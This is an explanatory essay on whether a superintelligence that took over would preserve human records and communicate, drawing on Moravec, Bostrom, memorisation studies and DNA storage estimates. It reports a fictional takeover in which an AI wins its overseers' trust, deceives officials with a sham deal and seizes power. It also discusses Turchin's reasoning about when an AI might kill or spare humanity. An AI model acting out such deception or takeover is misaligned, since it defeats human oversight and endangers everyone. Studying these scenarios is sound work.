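# Would a superintelligent AI that absorbed humanity preserve human knowledge and communicate with other minds?

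## What would it mean for an AI to absorb humanity?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought. Nobody has built one. Philosophers, roboticists and novelists have argued for decades about what such a system would do with people, and part of that argument concerns the knowledge held in humanity's books, recordings, skills and memories. If a superintelligence took control of the world and absorbed humanity, would it keep that knowledge? Would it talk to any remaining humans, or look for other minds elsewhere in the universe?

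LessWrong's *Superintelligence*, a reference page on a web forum about reasoning and AI, traces the definition to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1997 listed social skills, scientific creativity and general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence would outperform humans. A system that met this definition would be better at conversation than any human, so if it never spoke to us, the reason would not be a lack of ability.

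"Absorb" can refer to at least four processes, and people who discuss the subject often switch between them without noticing.

### Four kinds of absorption

An AI can absorb human writing by learning from it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, as it processes an enormous amount of text. Afterwards it can explain how a vaccine works without storing a medical textbook as a file. What it has learned is in the weights, and people generally can't recover the original pages from them.

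An archive is a copy of records from which a reader can recover the originals exactly. The Internet Archive, for example, copies web pages so that visitors can see a newspaper's site as it looked on a particular day in 2005. Archiving requires no understanding of the records, so a hard disk in a locked vault would count as an archive.

A brain scan, as futurists use the phrase, is a stored description of a brain, detailed enough in principle to run a copy of the mind. Hospital scans are far less detailed. In *After Life*, Hans Moravec (1989), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how such a scan might be made. In his scenario, the patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments map the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that models that layer. The patient then presses a button that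 lets the program stand in for the tissue. If nothing feels different, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer down, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. The running copy is called an upload. Philosophers dispute whether the patient would survive the operation or only leave a copy behind.

Merging living people into the AI goes further, because each person stops being a separate item in the collection. Moravec thought that minds running as programs could combine their memories, each tagged with the body it came from, and that in the long run everyone would remember mostly other people's experiences. He presented this as a superior form of communication. Five years later, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) described a harsher version, in which he imagined people and companies leaving Earth and rebuilding themselves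 as ever larger machines. Those that fall behind get eaten, and the winner reorganises their matter, energy and "useful thoughts" to serve its own goals. Some humans would negotiate the terms of their absorption beforehand, which Moravec compared to graduating students meeting recruiters, or to Faust taking bids for his soul.

The four processes keep different things. A trained model can retain a skill without retaining any of the documents that taught it. An archive keeps the documents but not the knowledge people never wrote down, such as how a particular midwife judged that a birth was going wrong. A brain scan might keep that knowledge too. A merger of the 1994 kind could keep the midwife's judgement and discard everything else about her, so even if an AI literally absorbed every living person, how much of them it preserved could vary.

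### Why intelligence does not settle what an AI would keep

None of this requires an AI with bad aims, since a national library could build the archive and Moravec's patient is a volunteer. Darker versions of the question involve a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, and an AI takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth.

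AI 2027, a fictional forecast from 2025, describes one takeover in detail. An American AI called Agent-5 reads its company's email and chat logs, becomes better at office politics than any group of humans, and wins the trust of the committee that is supposed to supervise it. It then advises most senior officials in Washington. In 2029 it and its Chinese rival propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both and look after everyone. The deal is a sham, because Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' own distorted aims. Diseases disappear and incomes soar while robot factories spread, and by early 2030 the only land left to expand into is where people live. In this story, absorbing human records makes the takeover easier, but we can't infer from that whether Agent-5 would keep the records afterwards.

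What it would mean for an AI to absorb humanity depends partly on what the AI wants. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. For example, learning Portuguese is an instrumental goal for someone who does it to get a job in Lisbon, but a terminal goal for someone who loves the language and would keep learning it even if the job fell through. Saying that an AI "wants" something need only mean that it picks actions that bring that thing about.

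Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in principle, an agent could have almost any terminal goal however intelligent it was, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't determine what they are. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips.

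A paperclip-making AI given the contents of the British Library could understand *Middlemarch* better than any critic and still place no value on the book. It would keep a metallurgy handbook while the handbook helped it make better paperclips, but would have no use for it after working out better metallurgy itself. It might keep the novel for a while as a guide to how humans think, if humans could still get in its way. Bostrom points out that in the standard formal model, information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions has zero value to that agent, and that an agent may even prefer to know less when storing knowledge uses resources. An equally intelligent AI whose terminal goal was to preserve every document humans ever wrote would guard the library for as long as it could.

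Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, made a similar point about people in a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, which Caplan (2016) printed with his replies. Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but you consist of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so leaving you alive would mean forgoing those paperclips. Leaving a shelf of books intact would also mean forgoing paperclips, though far fewer. Caplan, who argued the other side, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge.

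Intelligence may not make an AI nice, though some people expect it to. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, calls the supposed link between intelligence and morality sheer anthropomorphism, and adds that it fails even among humans, since clever but immoral people are easy to find. Such people show that intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, but it could still make morality more likely. Bostrom's 2012 paper has a better argument. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

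The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving an AI an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. He also thought some of a superintelligence's behavior could be predicted. If its designers succeed in giving it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited human motives, although the copying or later upgrades could corrupt them. Even if we know almost nothing about its terminal goals, we can ask which instrumental goals would serve nearly any terminal goal. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, better technology and more resources.

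The designers of a misaligned AI have by definition failed to give it the goals they intended, so predictions about what it would keep have to rest mostly on instrumental goals. Traits inherited from humans could change those predictions. Bostrom's example of inheritance was an emulated brain, but a system trained on human writing might also pick up some human tastes, possibly including a taste for human writing. Nobody knows how much of that would last into a superintelligence.

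### Keeping, speaking and being understood

People tend to conflate three questions: whether the AI would keep humanity's records, whether it would communicate, and whether humans could understand it if it did. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

After a takeover, an AI could copy every book, film, letter and web page into a store built to last a billion years, and never again send a message that any human could read. These choices are consistent, because the AI might find the archive worth consulting even if people had nothing to add to it.

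Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, came close to this picture. He imagined a universe full of "very unhuman disembodied superminds" whose affairs stand to human concerns as ours do to those of bacteria. They would still think about the human past occasionally, as a biologist sometimes thinks about one particular bacterium, and a powerful enough mind could recall a person so thoroughly that the person's thoughts and feelings ran again inside it. With enough such minds, he thought, all of human history would be replayed many times. However, the people in the replay are not in conversation with anyone. The replays would also be a poor archive for exact recovery, because Moravec allowed that some would be faithful and others artistically improved, and that nobody inside one could tell which kind it was.

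An AI could also communicate with other minds without preserving human knowledge. In AI 2027, nearly everyone with access to Agent-5 talks with it for hours every day, and it is charming, wise and extremely helpful. It talks to them to win their trust, and with it more autonomy. Once it no longer needs either, it loses that reason to talk, and the conversations don't commit it to preserving what humans know. Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* follows another pattern, in which a computer lectures humans for a time and then goes silent.

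People can fail to understand an AI even if it keeps their records and speaks to them. Moravec wrote in 1989 of people staring stupidly at machines that describe their discoveries in "baby-talk that we can understand". These people would hear true but simplified statements, and could not check how much had been left out. He found this prospect dismal enough to be a reason for uploading human minds.

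### Where the idea comes from

The modern picture of machines as humanity's heirs owes much to Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec observed that humans inherit both genes and culture, and that culture is increasingly stored outside human bodies, in libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture no longer needs the genes and passes directly from one generation of machines to the next. Humanity is then "usurped by its own artificial progeny", an outcome Moravec declined to call oblivion. In an article he adapted from the book, the machines also scan dolphins, elephants and whales, and copy the genetic information of simpler organisms into databanks. They spread this collection through space, where he thought it might be safer than on Earth, since at present genes and ideas often vanish along with the conditions that produced them. If they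 met another such civilisation, the two might merge. This vision depends on the assumption that the machines will value what they inherit. Moravec noted that no single mind could carry all of civilisation's knowledge and that each would have to choose what to keep, but he did not say why they would choose to keep human knowledge.

Later writers asked whether AIs would need humans for anything. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, in *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments*, asked LessWrong readers for examples, because he had almost none for a survey he was writing on AI risk. He had Samuel Butler's 1863 argument that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Sotala wanted arguments that destroying humans would lose something irreplaceable, rather than the familiar argument that AIs would gain more by trading with humans than by destroying them. One reader had interviewed the novelist Vernor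 Vinge, who described humanity as "a kind of backup system" because people could rebuild the machines if they all failed. Another remarked that storing much of humanity, or at least detailed scans and blueprints, seemed to require few resources compared with those of the solar system. This makes an AI more likely to keep something of us, but a need that a stored copy can meet would not protect living people. Butler's argument no longer applies once robots can build robots. Vinge's holds up better, because a backup has to be able to restart civilisation without help, which a library cannot do.

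As of early December 2026, the newest frontier model, the industry's term for its most capable systems, is GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said in November that superintelligence "is arriving" (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*), and *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) cites experts who think it may come as soon as next year. But Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes superintelligence as still hypothetical and reports that experts have not agreed on a technical threshold for it. It adds that AI systems help build their successors, but none has yet done so alone. An AI takeover is also hypothetical. Of the four kinds of absorption, only learning from text and archiving records exist today.

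## How much human knowledge have AI systems absorbed already?

Developers have gathered most of the web pages that automated programs can copy, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), and have trained language models on them. In one sense, AI has already absorbed most of humanity's public writing, but a model retains far less than it processes. It learns general patterns from nearly all of the text but exact wording from only a small part, and it learns nothing directly from what people never wrote down.

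### How a model learns from text

Training starts with a program that cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given "The capital of Portugal is", an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over tens of thousands of tokens. The program then looks up the actual next token, "Lisbon", and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight in the model would have made "Lisbon" more likely. It adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. For a large model, it repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

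Training on the sentence about Portugal shifts billions of weights by tiny amounts, and training on the next sentence shifts the same weights again. Shifts that help with many different texts add up, so the model learns English grammar and the capital of Portugal. Later shifts tend to overwrite those that help with only one text. The model usually loses the exact wording of a 2009 forum post about a broken boiler, although it may still have learned something about boilers from the post.

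An archive would store the boiler post and return it word for word. People can use a language model as part of an archive, but they also have to store a code for each text. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the code. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, recording that token takes one bit (a single 0 or 1). At a probability of one quarter it takes two bits, and at near certainty it takes almost none. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla 70B in this way to shrink a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. Reading the text back exactly requires both the code and the same model, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes. For one gigabyte of Wikipedia, the model takes up far more space than the method saves, but the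 method could save space overall for a collection of many terabytes.

### How much fits in the weights

If a model makes a text easier to compress, the model must contain some information about that text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure memorisation, which it separates from generalisation, or what a model learns about language or the world as a whole. A model that correctly completes "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have memorised the answer, or it may have learned to multiply. The paper therefore subtracts whatever a reference model that captures the general patterns could already predict, and counts only the remainder as memorisation of the text.

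To find the maximum a model could hold, the researchers trained models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits of information, making 704 bits per sequence. Since random sequences have no patterns to learn, a model could only get better at predicting them by memorising them. As the researchers added sequences, the amount a model memorised rose until it reached a limit, which was higher for larger models. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter, here meaning a weight. Storing every weight with twice as many digits barely raised it.

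When the researchers switched to real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. With larger training sets, they retained less about each passage and got better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store passages separately has to share information between them. If so, models lose exact wording partly because they are learning patterns that the passages share.

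We can use their figure for a rough estimate. Take a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model from Meta, and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

- 405 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 1.46 trillion bits, or about 180 gigabytes
- 15 trillion tokens × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes
- 180 gigabytes ÷ 60 terabytes ≈ 0.3%

This slightly understates the model's memory, because ordinary text is repetitive and takes up more space than its information requires. If all 60 terabytes compressed as well as Wikipedia did, they would shrink to about 5 terabytes, and the model could hold nearly 4% of that. Morris and colleagues put 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes, which would give 2.6%. By either estimate, well over 90% of the text doesn't fit.

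The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may not hold for a model with 405 billion parameters, since the models in the random-sequence experiment had at most 20 million. A formula based on the measurement made accurate predictions for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only about how easily someone could tell whether a given text had been in the training data. Other experiments have produced lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels, which would cut the 180 gigabytes to about 40. For facts rather than random data, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated 2 bits per parameter, and *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that their figure halved when the model saw each fact 100 times in training instead of 1,000.

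### Which books a model can recite

Averages like these hide huge differences between texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 14 models whose weights anyone can download had memorized text from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

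They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This test is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about once in 200 tries. They also tested a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage in it had a probability of even one in a quadrillion.

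Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and almost all of *1984*. It had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist* and under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel whose author was suing Meta. Most of the 200 books were like the play *M. Butterfly*, of which the model had memorised practically nothing except the copyright notice. It had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled at random from the whole of Books3.

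The researchers also tried to extract the entire *Harry Potter* book. They gave the model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and kept feeding its own output back to it, adding a chapter heading whenever it would have stopped. This produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, so the weights almost work as an archive for this one book.

A low score doesn't prove that a book is missing, because the score depends on how much of the book is in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But longer prompts helped little with other books, so the difference between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* is probably real.

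Limited storage capacity can't explain that difference by itself. *The Great Gatsby* has about 270,000 characters, which would compress to around 22 kilobytes at the rate Chinchilla achieved. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold over a million books of that length if it stored nothing else. But the same weights have to hold information from trillions of tokens, and text that appears many times in the training data has many more chances to affect them.

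Cooper and colleagues found signs of this in Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. When they tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce only a few famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. These quotations probably appeared on many websites in its training data. The researchers suspect that models reproduce popular books more easily for the same reason.

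Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment in *Hubble*. They planted book passages, biographies and other texts in a training set, some once and others up to 256 times. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the set, so a password that appeared once was easier to recover from a model trained on less text. Models could also forget a text that appeared early in training and never came back. Someone who wanted a future AI to remember their essay might therefore do better to get it quoted widely than to publish it once.

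Companies keep the weights of most of their strongest models private, which makes the models harder to test. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers it well established that some of these models have also memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text, by which he means the absolute amount, not the share of the training data. He is scathing about a paper that claimed to recover 85 to 90% of some books from private models after extra training. The paper counted matches of five words, where the usual minimum is about 37, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages to be recovered. A capable model could produce many five-word matches from a summary without having memorised the book.

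### What is missing

A model can know a fact without being able to recite any page that states it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. The hardest grade included the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. The best models answered about 22 to 28% of these questions correctly, and Li attributes some of those correct answers to lucky guesses and misgraded questions. The study has a single author, who graded questions partly by which existing models got them wrong, so the hardest grade was bound to be difficult. Still, the results suggest that current models are missing a great deal that people have put online.

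Li's comparison of 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026 is more informative. Newer models did not contain significantly more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning. Li argues that better training methods can pack reasoning skills into fewer weights but can't do the same for arbitrary facts. For example, the fact that students at a Chinese university started a particular hacking contest in 2014 can't be derived from general principles, so a model has to store the date or look it up.

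The same would apply to a superintelligence. It could presumably work out calculus again if every mathematics textbook vanished, but however intelligent it was, it might never recover the year a village choir was founded if the last record of the choir was lost.

Some knowledge, like a midwife's sense that a birth is going wrong, was never written down, though video might capture some of it. Other knowledge exists in writing that developers can't collect, such as medical files, company records and letters in attics. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have few documents online. If memorisation depends on repetition, a model is unlikely to memorise a folk tale that appears on one web page in a small language, even if the developer's software finds the page.

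An AI that had taken over could fill some of these gaps without training on anything new. In AI 2027, Agent-5 reads its company's email. The letters in attics would take more effort, but robots could scan them. But to get the skills and stories that exist only in people's heads, the AI would need the people themselves, or brain scans detailed enough to replace them.

### Do AI systems still need human text?

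Projections suggest that language models will outgrow the supply of public human writing, as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) notes. Developers have therefore turned to synthetic data, which is text that models generate to train other models. If synthetic data worked just as well, an AI could stop depending on human writing.

Early results were discouraging. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models can deteriorate when each one is trained on the previous one's output, a problem now called model collapse. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), such models gradually lose information about the real data.

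Suppose a program estimates the range of human heights from a sample of people, generates a new sample from that estimate, and then estimates the range again from the generated sample. The range will tend to narrow because a limited sample tends to miss the very tall and the very short. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a mathematical result that, in a simple model of this type, the variation disappears after enough rounds, as if everyone were the same height. Language models trained on model-generated text also lose unusual material first, which would include many of the obscure facts that models already struggle to retain.

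These experiments replaced human data with synthetic data, but developers don't have to. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when researchers kept the original data and added synthetic data to it. Other researchers have objected that this only delays the collapse, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* suggests that each round of training may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites work showing that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Researchers now mainly disagree about how much real data a developer needs and whether old data is enough.

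Training on a mixture of human and synthetic text can work better than training on human text alone. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of training data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same text-prediction accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone produced noticeably worse models. These models were much smaller than frontier models, for which the best proportions could be different.

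Even successful synthetic data comes largely from human writing. Much of it is web pages that a model has reworded to make them clearer or more useful for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* mentions one project that reworded two trillion tokens. Rewording produces more training text from the same pages, but it still requires human text to start from.

A superintelligence wouldn't necessarily need human text. Researchers on model collapse use human text as their real data because they want models that predict human text. An AI that wanted to design better alloys could get real data from a furnace and use failed experiments to correct its mistakes. If it wanted to predict how people behave, it would need evidence about people, and once there were no people left to observe, that evidence would have to come from records it had kept.

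## Would a superintelligence have a practical reason to keep human records?

An AI with no affection for books might still keep them because they helped it to do something else. It would have to compare what a record might be good for with what it gave up by storing it. The basic test is to keep a record if:

chance of a use × value of that use > cost of storage

The practical value of a record is the difference it makes to have it. If an AI needs a bridge and could design one in a minute, keeping the old drawings saves it only that minute, however badly it needs the bridge.

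By keeping records, the AI mainly gives up the best other use of the same resources. For the paperclip maximiser, that use is always making more paperclips. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram, so if the AI can turn any matter into paperclips, each gram of storage means about one fewer paperclip.

The chance that a record will be useful is harder to judge, because the AI may not have thought of the use yet. The value of keeping something in case a use turns up later is called option value. An AI that keeps the parish registers of Norfolk can still delete them in a thousand years, but it can't get them back once it has deleted the last copy. Alexey Turchin (2021) builds much of his case in *Message to Any Future AI* on this difference. He urges an AI to put off irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe, since its opinion of what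 is useful will probably change by then. He was mainly thinking of people, but the reasoning also applies to documents.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. An AI competing with a rival for territory might never recover what it lost while it was cataloguing human records. Option value therefore can't justify keeping records no matter how much time and resources that takes, and we need to know how much it would take.

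### What would the records weigh?

DNA is a useful benchmark for storage density because it can hold data far more densely than a hard disk and researchers have measured its capacity. Each letter in a DNA strand is one of four chemicals, so it can record two bits. A gram contains about 1.8 × 10^21 letters, and the review *DNA storage* puts the theoretical limit at about 460 exabytes (460 billion gigabytes) per gram. In practice, the strands are mixed together, so each one needs an address as well as its data, and a reliable archive needs several copies of every strand. *Probing the physical limits of reliable DNA data retrieval* (Organick, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes recovering files from an average of only ten copies of each strand, a density of about 17 exabytes per gram.

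In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, holds about 3,100 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% range of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. At 4 bytes per token, that is 12.4 petabytes. At the density that Organick and colleagues demonstrated, that text would weigh 0.7 milligrams. Even 200 million printed books, at half a megabyte of text each, would add only 0.1 petabytes.

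So the paperclip maximiser could store all the text on the web using less than a thousandth of the metal in a paperclip. If it saw a one-in-a-billion chance that the archive would help it make a million extra paperclips, the expected gain would be a thousandth of a paperclip, slightly more than the material used for storage.

Other media take up more room, though not much by the standards of a superintelligence. *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage* cites a forecast that worldwide demand for data storage would reach 175,000 exabytes by 2025. That much data, which would include an enormous amount of video and many duplicates, would fit in about 10 kilograms of DNA.

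Brain scans are much bigger. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published estimates of the storage needed for one human brain at several levels of detail, since nobody knew how much detail a running copy would require. Their version with only neurons and their connections has 10^15 connections. Each needs 4 bytes to record where it leads and 4 to record its state, which makes 8 petabytes in total. One such scan would hold about two-thirds as much data as all the text on the web. Adding the chemistry inside the cells raises the figure to an exabyte, and a full electron-microscope map of the brain would take about 1,000 exabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom call these order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

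For 8 billion living people, the totals are as follows:

| Collection | Data in exabytes | Mass at 17 exabytes per gram | Mass at the theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text on the web | 0.0124 | 0.7 milligrams | 0.03 milligrams |
| Brain scans: neurons and connections | 64 million | 3.8 tonnes | 140 kilograms |
| Brain scans: with cell chemistry | 8 billion | 470 tonnes | 17 tonnes |
| Brain scans: full microscope maps | 8 trillion | 470,000 tonnes | 17,000 tonnes |

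*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) estimates that the raw microscope images of one human brain would take up about 206 exabytes, a fifth of the 2008 estimate, and predicts that the data will shrink when software turns the images into a wiring diagram. Even the largest collection in the table would weigh about as much as one of the biggest oil tankers, fully loaded.

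Turchin makes the bolder claim that several milligrams of matter could store exabytes of data, enough to preserve the information about humans. At the demonstrated density, 5 milligrams of DNA would hold less than a tenth of an exabyte, so his estimate is more than ten times too high. At the theoretical limit, they would hold 2.3 exabytes, which roughly matches his estimate. Either amount would be plenty for humanity's writing but too little for everyone's brain scan. He also imagines that the same few milligrams might run complex simulations, but we can't judge that from DNA's storage density.

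### What the weight leaves out

Besides adding weight, storing records costs money. Writing data into DNA costs about $100 per megabyte, according to *DNA Data Storage*, an article on the trade website Blocks and Files. At that price, writing out the text of the web would cost $1.2 trillion. One copy on ordinary hard disks would cost about $136,000 at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte. An AI that had just taken over would presumably leave the text on disks, and could move it to something smaller once it had better technology.

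It could not do the same with brain scans. At the same disk price, storing the raw images of one brain would cost $2.26 billion, not counting the scanning. A young AI might therefore be able to keep everything people had written but almost nothing of what was in their heads. If it killed everyone at that stage, it could not scan them later.

An archive also decays. DNA can last a very long time in the right conditions, and *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage* mentions a bear whose DNA was still readable after 300,000 years. But packing data more densely means keeping fewer copies of each strand, which leaves less protection when strands break. *Information decay and enzymatic information recovery for DNA data storage* explores this trade-off in simulations. An AI that wanted its archive to last a billion years would have to recopy it periodically. It would also need a container. Blocks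 and Files estimates that a cubic centimetre of DNA could hold hundreds of petabytes at realistic packing densities. This is far below 17 exabytes per gram, but the text of the web would still fit in a tenth of a cubic centimetre.

Keeping human records would take so few resources that the AI may not find it worth deciding what to throw away. To discard the useless half of the web, it would have to work out which half was useless, and it would save about a third of a milligram. Turchin makes a similar argument about people, suggesting that an AI could avoid many hard philosophical questions about whether it will ever need humans by not killing them. The argument is stronger for text, which takes far fewer resources to keep than people do.

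The AI would have more practical reason to keep records that people had already digitised than to collect the rest. Sending robots to search attics for letters, for example, would take time and machinery, and the AI would have to do it before demolishing the houses.

### Why people and the planet cost more

Turchin thinks that keeping people alive would also take few resources. By his figures, the International Space Station weighs 300 tonnes and supports six people, or 50 tonnes per person. He assumes that a superintelligence could manage with 10 tonnes per person, or about 100 billion (10^11) tonnes for everyone alive. Earth weighs 6 × 10^21 tonnes, 60 billion times as much. He concludes that an AI would lose almost nothing by moving humanity into a space habitat.

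The habitat would take a tiny share of the AI's resources, but its 10^11 tonnes could instead become 10^17 paperclips. A paperclip maximiser would build it only if it expected people to bring it more than 10^17 paperclips in return. Keeping the text of the web would use less than one paperclip's worth of material, so even one extra paperclip in return would justify it. An AI whose desire for resources levelled off might not miss the 10^11 tonnes, so Turchin's calculation carries more weight for that kind of AI.

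Keeping people alive also takes energy every day. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and growing the food to supply that takes much more, whereas an archive can sit in a cold vault for centuries. People might also try to switch the AI off or build a rival. Turchin accepts that a young AI would worry about this far more than about our atoms. But he argues that an attempt at mass killing would provoke resistance, so the AI would do better to cooperate until no human weapon could harm it, and by then it would have no need to kill anyone. This is a decent argument against an early attack, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to devote 10^11 tonnes to people afterwards.

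If the AI only wants what people know, it could also keep that using less material. The better its copy of a person, the less practical reason it would have to keep that person alive. Even a full microscope map of one brain, stored in DNA, would weigh about 60 grams, while that person's share of the habitat would weigh 10 tonnes. Turchin himself recommends that an AI that has to kill humanity do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. At about 1.4 kilograms each, 8 billion frozen brains would weigh 11 million tonnes, roughly a nine-thousandth of the habitat's weight.

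Preserving the planet would require an AI to give up the most. Earth weighs about as much as Mercury, Venus and Mars combined, so it would be valuable to an AI that wanted to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around the Sun that captures most of its light. Turchin admits that Earth is "doomed" if the AI is in a rush, and that even a benevolent AI might be. He hopes that the asteroids would be easier to mine than Earth because of Earth's gravity. But he notes that the inner asteroids and the moons of the gas planets weigh much less than Earth, so mining them first might only delay Earth's destruction. He also argues that Earth may be one of the most unusual planets in the universe and worth preserving for the information in it. An AI could record much of that information before dismantling the planet, but it would lose whatever it hadn't measured.

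### What could the AI work out again?

Mathematics and physics are re-derivable, meaning an AI can recover them by reasoning or experiment. The year a village choir was founded is contingent, because it could have been different and only evidence can show what it was.

If a superintelligence could re-derive a record, the practical value of keeping it would be at most the work saved by not deriving it again. That saving could easily justify keeping a mathematics library, since finding a proof can take a great deal of computation and storing it takes almost none. If the AI did lose the library, it could work out the proofs again.

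Genomes and languages are harder to classify. An AI can read a tiger's genome or listen to people speaking Finnish while they exist, but once the tigers and the Finns are gone, it has only what it stored. An archive therefore becomes more valuable as the AI destroys the originals, and an AI about to dismantle Earth would have more reason to make a thorough record than one that planned to leave the planet alone. Genomes would take up little space. Both sets of a person's chromosomes come to about 1.6 gigabytes, so the genomes of everyone alive would fit in less than a gram of DNA. But an AI that only wanted a good enzyme might not need the genome it came from, because the AI could design another enzyme to do the same job.

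Contingent knowledge is irreplaceable, but an AI would have a practical reason to keep it only if it were useful. Records that help the AI predict people would lose that value once humans could no longer interfere with it.

Turchin suggests a longer-lasting use for the records, which is to help an AI expanding into space predict what it might meet there. The galaxy has so many planets that we might expect to see signs of other civilisations, but we don't, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. By running detailed simulations of human history, the AI could study how often a species like ours builds an AI, what kind of AI it builds and how often it destroys itself first. Humanity would be the only such species the AI had observed closely, so the AI might value this example highly even though a single case is a poor sample. It would probably care more about the invention of the transistor than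 about village life, but it couldn't be sure in advance which details mattered. Turchin adds that an AI might trade information about humans with alien AIs.

He also argues that only people know what an AI's goals were supposed to be, so an AI that killed them might never find out. It could instead learn this from good records of what its designers meant, but this would only matter to an AI that cared what they meant.

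These uses are speculative, and some records would serve none of them. But text takes so few resources to keep that one plausible use would be enough reason to keep it.

### Might the AI think someone was testing it?

Turchin has another argument for sparing humanity, which doesn't depend on humans being useful. An AI that seems to have taken over the world might be inside a simulation that someone is running to see how it treats its creators. If it kills everyone, the people or AIs running the test will switch it off.

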